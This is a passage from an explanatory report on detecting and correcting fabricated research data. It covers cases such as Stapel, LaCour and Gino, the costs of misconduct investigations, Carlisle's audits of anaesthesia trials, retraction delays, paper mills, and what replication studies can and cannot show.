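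Two journals retracted further papers in January 2012. Coombes doesn't think that requiring researchers to publish their data and code would have prevented the problems, but it might have let him find them sooner and made them easier for others to confirm.

### Checking a whole career

Once a researcher is proved to have faked one result, the rest of their work needs checking too. The best-documented example is Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Three young researchers in his department watched him for months and reported him in late August 2011. The university suspended him in early September, and he confessed. Three other young researchers had earlier warned faculty managers about irregular datasets, and two professors had thought his data too good to be true, but nobody took the matter further, according to *Falende wetenschap* (2012) by the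 Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, which represented the three universities where Stapel had worked.

Stapel often planned a study in detail with a co-author, including the questionnaires and the number of participants, and then invented the answers. In other studies, real participants answered the questions and a student assistant usually entered the answers, but Stapel altered the file before passing it to the doctoral student who would analyse it. He also gave colleagues invented datasets that he claimed to have had for years, and invited them to write up the results. The committees found no evidence that any co-author had knowingly helped him.

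He confessed, but he couldn't remember how he had produced some of the papers, and he warned that his list of fakes might contain mistakes, so it could have included honest papers or omitted fabricated ones. The committees therefore examined everything he had published. As far as they knew, nobody had ever done this with a fraudster's work. It took ten committee members and six statisticians more than 14 months. The committees called the work labour-intensive and expensive but didn't report the hours.

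When the investigators sorted participants by score instead of participant number, they found blocks of answers that Stapel had copied from one experiment to another. They were also suspicious of handwritten questionnaires with no skipped questions, because real people skip some. The effects were also too large. In some of Stapel's papers, the experimental manipulation explained 85% or even 95% of the variation in the outcome. In a comparison sample from leading journals, it explained 22% on average, and less than 35% in four cases out of five.

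Levelt and his two fellow chairs reported in a 2013 letter to *The Psychologist* that, of 137 publications, 55 (40%) were proven fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Many fakes would probably have stayed in the literature if only the papers that the whistleblowers knew about had been retracted. But retracting everything would have removed up to 72 publications beyond those 65, including some based on data that students had collected themselves. The committees also changed some of their provisional judgements after hearing from co-authors, which a blanket rule wouldn't have allowed.

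How much the three committees investigating Stapel could prove depended on which data files had survived. The Tilburg committee had data for 38 of the 46 experimental articles it examined, and the Groningen committee had data for 29 of 45. Together, these two committees established all 55 proven cases of fraud. The Amsterdam committee, which examined the oldest work, had no data for any of its 32 publications. It reported only "evidence of fraud" in seven of them, because a very improbable pattern isn't legal proof when the data are gone and the author denies the charge. Stapel says he committed no fraud in Amsterdam, which may be true, but if he did invent data there, the loss of the files has kept it from being proved.

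The investigating committees criticised the field for noticing so little. Stapel had some 70 co-authors, and many reviewers and 18 doctoral examination committees had also read his work. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers, objected that the reviewers were reading the work of a star with an unblemished reputation, while the investigating committees already knew that most of the research was fraudulent.

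The objection has some merit. An anomaly like the impossible average in the invented sleep study multiplies the odds of fabrication by 16. A reviewer who initially puts the probability of fabrication at 1% should raise it to about 14%, which justifies a polite question to the author. An investigator who starts at 40% should raise it to about 91%. However, the people who raised the alarm in Tilburg didn't have hindsight either. In one article the averages of supposedly independent repetitions agreed to four decimal places, which a reviewer could have seen by reading the results.

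### Fakes caught through posted data

In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green of Columbia University. They reported that a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla started a pilot study to extend the work, but far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. They called the survey company LaCour said he had used, which had never heard of the project.

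With Peter Aronow, they then examined the data LaCour had made available. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, released on 19 May 2015, showed that his first round of answers was practically indistinguishable from part of a 2012 national survey. The later rounds looked like the first round with random noise added. Green had already asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did so on 28 May. LaCour admitted giving false information about his funding and about payments to participants, but stood by the results. He could not produce the original survey data.

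Fabricated data based on a real survey can look realistic enough that tests for unnatural distributions may miss it, but in this case other political scientists could find the original survey. Telephoning the survey company took even less effort than the statistics. The correction was then quick because Green, one of the two authors, cooperated and asked the editors for a retraction.

Exposing LaCour's data showed that his evidence was worthless but left open whether the kind of conversation he claimed to have studied can change minds. It may, because in 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported a real experiment in which a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

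A recent case at Radboud University in the Netherlands also began with a posted file, but the correction took much longer. In early 2025 a psychologist there published a survey of 274 employees who had seen a manager mistreat a colleague. He posted a table with one row per participant. After the university dismissed him over an unrelated matter, people who had already noticed irregularities in his data handling looked at the table and found that 233 of the 274 participants shared values with another participant. Whole columns seemed to have been pasted elsewhere and shuffled, according to *Reconstruction* in the university magazine Vox.

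The psychologist denied any intent and blamed human or technical error, perhaps while merging files. The integrity committee rejected this explanation because there were too many duplicates and they didn't follow a consistent pattern. It also couldn't find the original questionnaires, even in his account with the survey software. The complainants and the committee both suspected that he had reworked data from a former student's thesis, but the committee considered this unproven without the original files.

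The university upheld the complaint in March 2026, about 13 months after the paper appeared. When Vox published its account, at least ten other publications had cited the paper, and the journal had neither retracted it nor warned readers, although the psychologist said he had requested a retraction. He had also withdrawn the other datasets he had posted, which makes his remaining papers harder to check. Posting data lets readers flag problems with little effort while the file stays online, but it doesn't ensure that editors will act on them.

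### When the raw data match

Comparing published data with the original file exposes many fakes, but it fails if the fabricator corrupts the original. Uri Simonsohn describes such a case in *The Impersonator* (2024). He is one of three researchers who run Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious data in behavioural science. The case concerns a 2017 paper by Ping Dong and Chen-Bo Zhong, which reported that people in darker rooms thought they were less likely to catch a contagious disease.

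An anonymous reader noticed several anomalies, and the journal retracted the paper in 2018 with the authors' agreement. The retraction notice mentioned only that the assignment of participants to rooms hadn't been random. Simonsohn considered this one of the more innocent-looking problems. In one study, for instance, somebody had removed very high values from one group and very low values from the other. In another, the first two rounds of data collection showed no effect, but the third showed a huge one.

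Simonsohn and the reader asked the authors for access to that last study's records on Qualtrics, a commercial survey service, and got it. They expected the records to differ from the posted data, but the two matched perfectly. Qualtrics marks any answer that a researcher edits later, and none of these answers were marked. So the data were either real or faked before they reached the server.

The server had also recorded when each survey began and ended. Participants were supposed to sit at separate computers in groups of three, one of whom was an assistant who coughed to make the others worry about infection. In the first two rounds, people in the same session usually started at almost the same second. In the third, their start times were spread out, as if one person were walking from computer to computer. The surveys on the three computers started in the same order in each of the last 15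 sessions. If the six possible orders were equally likely, the probability of that would be about 1 in 78 billion.

In the third round, the two supposed students in a session also spent similar amounts of time on the survey (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.11 in the earlier rounds). Once, a new participant started four seconds after the previous one had finished at the same computer, although the fastest changeover in the earlier rounds had taken 245 seconds. In another session, the coughing assistant began after both students had finished. Simonsohn concluded that one person had impersonated participants at all three computers in the laboratory where the study was supposed to take place.

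This fake took more effort than typing numbers into a spreadsheet, because somebody had to fill in each survey. It also made the usual comparison with the original file useless, since an independent record of the answers can show that nobody changed them later, but not that different people gave them. The investigators therefore had to invent new tests. The fabricator had produced plausible answers but overlooked the timing of the surveys.

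According to Simonsohn, Zhong didn't help collect or analyse the data. The University of Toronto later found it likely that Dong had fabricated data in her doctoral thesis and revoked her degree. Data Colada had planned to publish its analysis in January 2019, but the day before, its members received an email from an unknown sender that they took for a possible death threat. After talking to the police and the FBI, they postponed the post until June 2024, so more than five years of the delay had nothing to do with the difficulty of the analysis.

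### Lawsuits and confidential data

Critics can also face legal bills. In autumn 2021 Data Colada privately gave Harvard its concerns about four papers by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. It published those concerns in a series of posts in June 2023. For one study, it argued that somebody had moved participants between experimental groups, citing the order of the rows and a hidden record of calculations in the Excel file. Harvard investigated and found Gino responsible for misconduct. She denies ever falsifying data.

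In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard and the three Data Colada bloggers for $25 million, alleging defamation among other things. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence. A federal judge dismissed the claims against them in September 2024 but let Gino pursue a claim that Harvard had broken its contract with her. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 and later filed a counterclaim.

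The lawsuit was still going on in mid-2026 and had come to involve people outside the original dispute. *Is fabricating data worse than fabricating results?* (2026), a July post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, includes a letter from the researcher Andy King. He wrote that Harvard's lawyers had questioned him under oath a few weeks earlier. Much of the questioning concerned his own replications and criticism of work by a different Harvard professor.

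Such risks are part of a critic's costs even if no lawsuit follows. Suppose that publishing a criticism carries a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a $300,000 legal bill. The expected bill is $15,000, which could easily exceed the value of the hours spent on the analysis. Someone without savings or an employer's backing may reasonably decide to keep quiet. An anonymous reader who writes to an editor faces less risk but is easier to ignore.

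In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper reporting that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, who then discovered 44% more materials. He didn't name the company, and its data were confidential, so outsiders had almost nothing to analyse and couldn't do as Broockman and Kalla had done and ask the organisation whether the project existed.

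In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research took his doubts about the technology and the laboratory to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists who had praised the work. Acemoglu and Autor alerted the university. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. It also said that he was no longer at MIT.

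MIT didn't publicly say that he had invented the data. It said privacy law and its own rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. A public statement of no confidence can come much sooner than a formal finding of misconduct, and it is enough to warn readers. The statement took about four months here, compared with nine years for the formal finding against Potti. But outsiders can't tell from such a statement what the investigators found, or learn how to recognise a similar case.

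### The cases compared, and the ones nobody knows about

| Case | What made people suspicious, or settled the matter | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potti | Mismatched genes and labels, then a false scholarship claim and trial records | 13 days from first questions to first error report; 9 years to the ORI finding | Misconduct finding and retractions; more than 1,500 hours of outside reanalysis |
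| Stapel | Months of observation by junior colleagues, then a confession | About 15 months from the report to the university to the final report | Fraud established in 55 publications |
| LaCour | A failed pilot, a call to the survey company and a match with an older survey | 9 days from the critics' report to retraction | Retracted; LaCour stood by the results |
| Radboud | Repeated values in a posted table | About 13 months from publication to the university's decision | Complaint upheld; retraction pending when Vox reported |
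| Dong | Patterns in the answers, then start and finish times on a server | About a year from publication to retraction; more than 5 years' delay to the full analysis | Retracted; university revoked her doctorate over her thesis |
| Gino | Row order and hidden records in a spreadsheet | About 3.5 years from the private complaint to loss of tenure | Gino denies misconduct; lawsuit still going on in mid-2026 |
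| Toner-Rodgers | An outsider's doubts about the technology and laboratory | About 4 months from first doubts to MIT's statement | MIT disowned the paper without publishing a finding of fabrication |

The times don't rank the cases by difficulty, because they run between different events and measure delay rather than effort. Only the Potti case has an estimate of the work involved. In most of the cases, somebody flagged the problem with modest effort, and the long delays came later, when an institution had to respond. Unlike the dispute over the STAP stem-cell papers, none of these cases ended with a full repetition of the original study.

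Somebody noticed the fraud in all seven of these cases, but many fabricated results are probably never noticed. Coombes cites a survey of several thousand scientists with US federal health funding in which 0.3% admitted falsifying data in the previous three years. He also cites an estimate that the two main US agencies confirm about 20 cases of misconduct a year, including plagiarism. If the survey's rate held for a hypothetical population of 100,000 scientists, about 100 a year would be falsifying data, at least five times as many as the agencies confirm. Some scientists who falsify data presumably don't admit it in surveys.

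The frauds that come to light are also likely to be the clumsier ones. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees observed that filling in a table by hand, as Stapel did, almost certainly produces results that differ from real ones, whereas more advanced statistical methods of fabrication need not. Chris Klaassen, a statistician on the Amsterdam committee, says in Mare's *Fraud experts* that people are very bad at making up data, so Stapel's inventions showed in his publications. He adds that a researcher who leaves out unwanted data will probably leave no sign in the article, so an investigator has to compare every article with its underlying files, if they still exist.

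Differences in skill among fabricators can distort the record of known frauds. Suppose that 70 of 100 fabricators type their data by hand and have a 50% chance of exposure, while the other 30 simulate their data competently and have a 2% chance. On average, 35 of the first group and fewer than one of the second will be caught. Competent fabricators then make up 30% of the total but less than 2% of the known cases. Anyone judging from the known cases alone would conclude that fabricators nearly always make visible mistakes.

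A different bias makes refutation seem to take more work in this case, as in other famous debunkings. Baggerly and Coombes spent 1,500 hours on the Duke signatures because colleagues wanted to use them and patients were at risk, so the figure is a poor guide to the time needed to refute an ordinary fake. A careful fake could take longer.

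## Institutional records: what investigations cost and how long corrections take

Baggerly and Coombes, who were outsiders, counted the hours they spent refuting the Duke signatures. An institution has to do different work to establish fabrication. *The Costs and Underappreciated Consequences of Research Misconduct* (Michalek, Hutson and colleagues, 2010) estimated what a single case cost the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York.

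### The bill for one investigation

Someone accused a senior scientist at the institute of enhancing and fabricating images and data in a federal grant application. Two administrators read the allegation and decided it deserved an inquiry. A panel of seven, which only had to decide whether to open a full investigation, then examined more than a dozen figures from the application and emails between the scientist and staff.

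The institute seized the laboratory's notebooks and copied its hard drives with help from an outside forensics company. A committee of eight met ten times. It traced the suspicious figures back to the notebooks and electronic files, and interviewed the scientist, the complainant and other members of the laboratory.

| Stage | Direct cost |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the allegation | $1,000 |
| Inquiry | $13,000 |
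| Securing notebooks, computers and drives | $10,000 |
| Investigation committee, in meetings | $78,000 |
| Investigation committee, outside meetings | $430,000 |
| Clerical support | $2,500 |
| Checking the scientist's other grants and manuscripts | $4,000 |

These rows add up to $538,500. The published total of nearly $525,000 seems to leave out the first two.

Proving misconduct cost much more than finding grounds to suspect it. By the end of the inquiry, the institute had spent $14,000 and had good grounds for suspecting misconduct. Everything after that cost about $524,500, or 37 times as much. The first row somewhat understates the cost of flagging the problem because it leaves out the complainant's work in finding it, which nobody priced.

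The committee's hours are less certain. Its eight members spent "well over 100 hours" in meetings and about 700 outside them, but it is unclear from the paper whether these figures are per member or combined. The dollar figures suggest they are per member. If 700 hours is the combined total, the members' time outside meetings cost $614 an hour, which is implausible for salaried professors. If each member spent 700 hours, the total is 5,600 hours at about $77 an hour, close to the $80 an hour that the institute paid for checking the scientist's other work. Adding 800 hours of meetings gives 6,400 hours, more than four times what Baggerly and Coombes spent.

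Ten meetings that took up 100 hours of each member's time would have lasted ten hours each, which fits this reading badly. If the hours were instead a combined total, and an hour cost $80, the committee's time was worth $64,000 and the whole case cost about $95,000. Michalek and colleagues call their estimates a "best guess". Even on the lower figure, the work after the inquiry cost nearly six times as much as the work before it.

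The paper doesn't estimate how long the misconduct took. If the scientist spent 40 hours on the figures (a guess), the committee needed 160 times as long on the first reading and 20 times as long on the second.

Michalek and colleagues also multiplied their direct costs by the 217 allegations that reached ORI in one year, and got more than $110 million. This assumes that every allegation leads to a full investigation. Loikith and Bauchwitz (2016) report in *The Essential Need for Research Misconduct Allegation Audits* that institutions dismiss over 87% of US biomedical allegations before any inquiry. At that rate, about 28 of the 217 would go further, and the total would be closer to $15 million. Some of those dismissals may have been mistakes, but institutions didn't have to keep auditable evidence for them, so outsiders can't check.

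### Estimates that count other things

*Research misconduct oversight* (Gammon and Franzini, 2013) estimated the costs of 17 cases that ORI reported between 2000 and 2005, which ranged from $116,160 to $2,192,620 per case. Roswell Park's bill falls inside that range, but the two aren't directly comparable because Gammon and Franzini also included the federal funding behind the research, the cost of monitoring the researcher afterwards and the cost of retracting papers (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014, *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*).

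Stern and colleagues estimated that papers retracted for misconduct had each used an average of $392,582 in research funding, a figure that excludes the cost of refuting them. They took US papers retracted for misconduct between 1992 and 2012 and looked up the grants that each one cited from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research. They divided each grant by the number of papers it had supported, so a $2 million grant with ten papers counted as $200,000 for each. They could do this for 149 of 291 papers. The median was $239,381, lower than the average because a few papers had used up very large grants.

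This makes the figure a rough guide to the price of research. By its own estimate, Roswell Park spent more than twice the median on establishing misconduct in one grant application. Proving misconduct can therefore cost more than the research it discredits, as it seems to have done with the STAP papers, which claimed a simple way to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. The Japan Times (2015) reported that RIKEN, the Japanese research institute responsible, spent about ¥145 million on the study and the misconduct investigation together. The study accounted for ¥53.2 million, which leaves about ¥92 million for the investigation.

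### What raw data reveal

Roswell Park's committee could open the laboratory's notebooks. A journal editor normally sees only the manuscript, and one editor has measured how much difference that makes. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, checked every randomised controlled trial submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For some he also obtained individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reported these results:

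| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Carlisle counted copied tables, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and wrong calculations as "false data", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it.

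A typical spreadsheet gave him about 4,500 cells to examine, whereas a paper might report ten averages describing the participants at the start of the trial. One published trial had passed through five revisions before he saw its spreadsheet of 536 rows. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that somebody had copied whole segments. In another case he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Most trials with false data had passed his usual statistical check on the published averages.

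But Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019 he asked for data only when he was already suspicious of a trial, which he was for 16 of 314. After that the journal routinely requested data from the countries that submitted the most trials, including China, Egypt, India, Japan and South Korea, and he obtained spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials. Both rules could have concentrated bad trials in the group with spreadsheets, in which case comparing 44% with 2% exaggerates the benefit of seeing the data.

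Suspicion alone can't explain the gap. Subtracting from his totals gives false data in 8 of the 16 trials he had picked out as suspicious and in 59 of the 137 (43%) from the later period. Selection by country is harder to rule out. Among trials with spreadsheets, he found false data in nine of ten from Egypt and two of eleven from Japan. He also knew where each trial came from when he judged it, and he acknowledges that his expectations may have magnified a bias.

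Comparing all the trials in each period avoids bias from his choice of which authors to ask. He found false data in 4% of submissions before the policy change and 29% after it. The quality of submissions may also have changed, and he may have become better at spotting fakes or quicker to suspect them, but the rise is about sevenfold, large enough that access to the data probably explains much of it.

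The *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* wrongly gives 44% as the share of all trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* that were based on false data. That figure applies only to a selected group of trials, and the share of all submissions was 14%. The checklist also describes 26% as entirely fabricated, but Carlisle labelled those trials "zombie", which doesn't establish fabrication. He sometimes found more false data on a second or third look, so the true share of trials with false data could be higher than 14%.

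*Anaesthesia* later tried a less selective policy. For nine months from June 2023, it requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). Waiting until after publication to request data is risky because they are often unavailable by then (Bramley, 2024, *Risk of bias and problematic trials*). The latter paper found that problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but that editors couldn't otherwise reliably distinguish them from other trials.

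Access to raw data makes many fakes easy to flag, though not competently simulated ones, but checking the data can take a long time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one file, and another journal may have to repeat the work, because a journal that rejects a trial usually can't warn others about it. At least 15 of the trials he called zombies had been published by the time he wrote. Almost three years later, Medical Brief reported that most of them had been published in other journals.

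### From publication to retraction

Correcting the record after a false result is published often takes years. Recent figures mostly cover misconduct as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to fabrication. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median time from publication to retraction of 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors. Of all the retracted papers in that study, 18% took more than five years to retract. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* gives a median of 849 days, or about 28 months, for misconduct. A fair estimate for fabrication is therefore one and a half to two and a half years, though many cases take much longer. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports a median of 1,568 days, more than four years, for 1,080 retractions of every kind at the publisher PLoS.

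Mass retractions can make the process look faster than it is. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that papers retracted for misconduct lasted 1.42 years on average, while those retracted for honest errors lasted 2.33. The misconduct figure is low because of a wave of retractions in 2023, mostly of papers published the year before. These averages also leave out false papers that haven't been retracted yet, so a 2022 paper that a journal retracts in 2032 won't add its ten-year delay to the average until then.

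The delay is counted from publication, so it includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. The analysis after that may be short. Baggerly and Coombes sent their first error report 13 days after their first questions, and Carlisle's longest analysis took a few working days.

Institutions then take much longer. Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, cites a minimum of 10 months for an investigation, which may be an underestimate, and notes that some take several years. *Anaesthesia* asked an institution to investigate the trial with 536 rows, and the investigation was unfinished more than a year later. Carlisle adds that the journal's editors spent many hours trying unsuccessfully to contact ethics committees and regulators abroad.

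Legal proceedings can add years and, by Kennedy's account, fees of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some of that delay comes from appeals, which protect people from wrongful findings. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher, accused the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari of misconduct over a paper published in 1986. ORI found that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated and falsified data, but a federal appeals panel overturned the finding in 1996, as *Policies and Initiatives Aimed at Addressing Research Misconduct in High-Income Countries* recounts.

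Editors cause some of the remaining delay. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* lists inconsistent retraction procedures and disagreements among authors or institutions as likely reasons. Nobody has a good estimate of how long each stage takes on average. In older studies summarised in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), the delay was 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 months for honest mistakes. The difference of roughly 4 to 17 months might come from the extra work of handling an accusation, but fabricated results may also take longer to notice because their authors hide the problem.

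Editors could avoid much of the wait by retracting a paper because its data are unreliable and leaving the question of fabrication to the university. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* points out that readers mainly want to know whether they can rely on the result, and that why the data are wrong matters little to them. Under this approach, some honest authors would have retractions that readers associate with fraud, which is a good reason to word the notices carefully.

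### Paper mills

Slow corrections do more damage when the supply of false papers is growing. Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced papers, many of them fabricated, to people who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) combined experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. They found that the number published each year was doubling every 1.5 years, while scientific articles overall were doubling every 15 years. Retractions were doubling every 3.3 years, and articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers, were doubling every 3.6 years.

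A number that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. If both trends continued for six years, suspected paper-mill articles would multiply by 16 and retractions by about 3.5. The number of suspected articles per retraction would double roughly every 2.75 years.

The retraction figure looks reliable. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites growth of 22.09% a year between 2000 and 2022, or a doubling about every 3.5 years. The paper-mill figure is less reliable because it includes only articles that somebody has noticed. If more people look for them each year, or software makes them easier to find, the count will rise even if the mills' output doesn't. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that experts believe most paper-mill articles remain undetected. The articles in the count are also only suspected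 paper-mill products, and nobody has established fabrication in each one.

Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 suspected articles that Richardson and colleagues could match to a database, and the team expects the eventual share to be only about 25%. Journals had also retracted 34.1% of a separate set of 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images, although the duplication means the studies can't all have happened as described.

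Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, shares Ma's concern that fraudulent papers are becoming almost free to produce while peer review remains expensive.

Mass-produced fabrications are easier to flag, however, because they leave patterns that a lone fabricator who invents one careful dataset does not. A paper mill that reuses images links its papers to one another, so a reader who finds one duplicate may expose a whole batch. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Journals now issue most of their retractions in batches of more than ten, which spreads the work of an investigation over many papers.

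The businesses involved also adapt. The Academic Research and Development Association, one of those that Richardson and colleagues tracked, advertises guaranteed publication in a list of journals. Scopus, a large index of scholarly journals, removed several of these journals in 2020 and 2021. The business took them off its website in May 2021 and later replaced them with new ones.

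## Replication studies: testing a suspect result by repeating it

Forensic reanalysis exposed the Duke signatures because the published files contained mismatched genes and labels. When a competent fabricator leaves no such mistakes, the main way to find out whether the result is true is to repeat the study with new data. The replicator then has to pay for the volunteers, mice and laboratory time that the fabricator did without.

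### What a failed replication shows

Suppose a second laboratory gives the supplement from the invented sleep study to new volunteers, and they sleep no better. The original researcher may have made up the data, or the first result may have been an honest fluke. The second laboratory could also have missed a real effect by chance, or the two studies could differ in a way that matters, for example if the new volunteers were older or took capsules from a weaker batch. The original researcher can suggest such a difference in a one-line email, but testing it may take another study.

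In *ECR Asks*, Wilson (2026) interviewed Timothy Clark, a fish physiologist at Deakin University in Australia who has reported several suspected frauds. Clark complained that biologists can explain away almost any conflict between results as a "population effect", even when the process studied is too basic to differ between populations.

Honest results also fail to replicate quite often. The best recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). In a SCORE study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they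 could and had each plan reviewed in advance. Most of their samples were easily large enough to detect an effect of the originally reported size. Even so, they found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for only 49.3% of the papers.

If about half of honest papers fail to replicate, a failed replication is only weak evidence of fabrication. Even if every fabricated result failed, the likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.5 = 2, which would raise an initial 1% probability of fabrication to about 2%. By comparison, the impossible average in the sleep study multiplied the odds by 16. A failed replication would be stronger evidence in a field where honest results nearly always replicate, but SCORE's figures cover only positive results in the social and behavioural sciences.

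People can also disagree about whether a replication failed. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 published criteria to their results, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion.

### The small-telescopes rule

A study with very few participants will usually miss a real effect, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to call a replication a failure whenever its result isn't statistically significant. In *Small telescopes* (2015), Uri Simonsohn, whose analysis exposed the impersonated survey participants, proposed a stricter test, which is whether the replication shows that any real effect is too small for the original study to have detected. Similarly, if an astronomer reports seeing a planet through a small telescope and a larger telescope shows nothing there, the planet may still exist, but the first astronomer probably didn't see it.

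Simonsohn sets the threshold at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The replicator then tests whether the true effect is smaller than that. If there is no effect, a replication with 2.5 times the original sample has about an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below the threshold (Lakens, 2015).

When a study compares two groups of *n* people, the difference between the groups can be measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people vary. The standard error of that difference (its typical chance error) is about √(2/*n*), or 0.32 for an original study with 20 people per group.

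1. The original result is statistically significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.32, or about 0.62.
2. If the true difference is 0.48, chance pushes the observed one above 0.62 about a third of the time. Simonsohn's line is therefore at 0.48.
3. A replication with 2.5 × 20 = 50 people per group has a standard error of 0.2. It rejects a true difference of 0.48 if the observed one is below 0.48 − 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.15.
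4. If the supplement does nothing, the observed difference will be below 0.15 about 78% of the time, close to the 80% that the rule promises.

If the supplement had no effect, a replication with only 20 people per group would rule out an effect of 0.48 45% of the time, so it would more likely than not leave the question open.

A replication needs 2.5 times the original sample under this rule, so repeating a study that reported two groups of 20 takes 100 people. If each person costs $30 to recruit and test (an invented figure), the replication costs $3,000. A fabricator can change the group size in a simulation program from 20 to 400 in a second, and the replication then needs 1,000 people per group and costs $60,000. But a claim to have tested 800 people also gives investigators more outside records to check.

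A replicator who wants only to show that the reported effect is too large can often manage with far fewer people. If the true effect is zero, rejecting a reported difference of *d* standard deviations with 80% probability takes about

*n* = 2 × (2.49 / *d*)²

people per group. A reported difference of one standard deviation requires 13 per group instead of 50:

| Reported difference | Claimed people per group | Needed to reject the reported difference | Needed under the small-telescopes rule |
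|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 138 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 310 | 1,000 |

Replication can quickly refute a fabricated result if the claimed effect is very large. In some of Stapel's papers, the manipulation explained 85% of the variation in the outcome, which for two groups of equal size means that their averages differed by almost five standard deviations. Repeating the study with a handful of volunteers would have been enough to show that the effect was not that large. A fabricator who claims a modest effect in a large sample makes replication much more expensive.

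The smaller test also proves less, because rejecting a difference of 1.0 leaves open a difference of 0.3, which might still be useful in a sleep remedy. Even honest estimates tend to shrink when a study is repeated, so a smaller effect in a replication does not by itself show that the original was fabricated. Tyner and colleagues found that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

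The choice of test makes a large difference to how many papers count as replicated. In SCORE, the median sample was 545 in the replications, about 2.6 times the 206 in the original studies. About 69% of the papers replicated by the small-telescopes criterion, compared with 49% by statistical significance. Many of the replications that failed by statistical significance therefore didn't rule out an effect that the original study could have detected.

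### Repeating cancer experiments

Laboratory biology experiments are harder to repeat than surveys. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives the best account of how much harder. Between 2013 and 2020, their Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. It completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Each took an average of 197 weeks, from choosing the paper to having the replication accepted for publication, and cost about $53,000.

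The delays began before the lab work did. The team needed the original data to work out how large each replication should be, but the data were openly available for only four of the 193 experiments. Even after contacting the authors, the team got no data for 68% of the experiments. None of the experiments was described fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the authors questions. For 32%, the authors did not help at all or never replied.

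One author did agree to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA that the experiment required. More than a year later, the institutions still hadn't finished the transfer agreement, so the replicators remade the plasmid themselves.

Experts reviewed each plan in advance, but two-thirds of the 76 experiments the team started needed changes once under way. The team could fully make the changes in only 41% of those cases. One experiment needed at least 80% of a population of cancer cells to carry a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached that level and gave up as the costs rose.

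Errington and colleagues stress that an unfinished replication doesn't refute a claim, because it never tests it. It can raise doubts if it suggests that the original method couldn't have worked either. But the funder still pays for the attempt, and the original author can say that the replicators lacked skill. Replications of 11 of the 29 papers with approved plans ended with unfinished experiments, and *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* notes that work on four of those papers stopped without any experimental outcome.

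These obstacles help a fabricator. Leaving details out of a methods section takes no effort and doesn't look suspicious, because none of 193 experiments in leading journals came with a full description. Ignoring a replicator's emails doesn't look suspicious either, because many authors do it.

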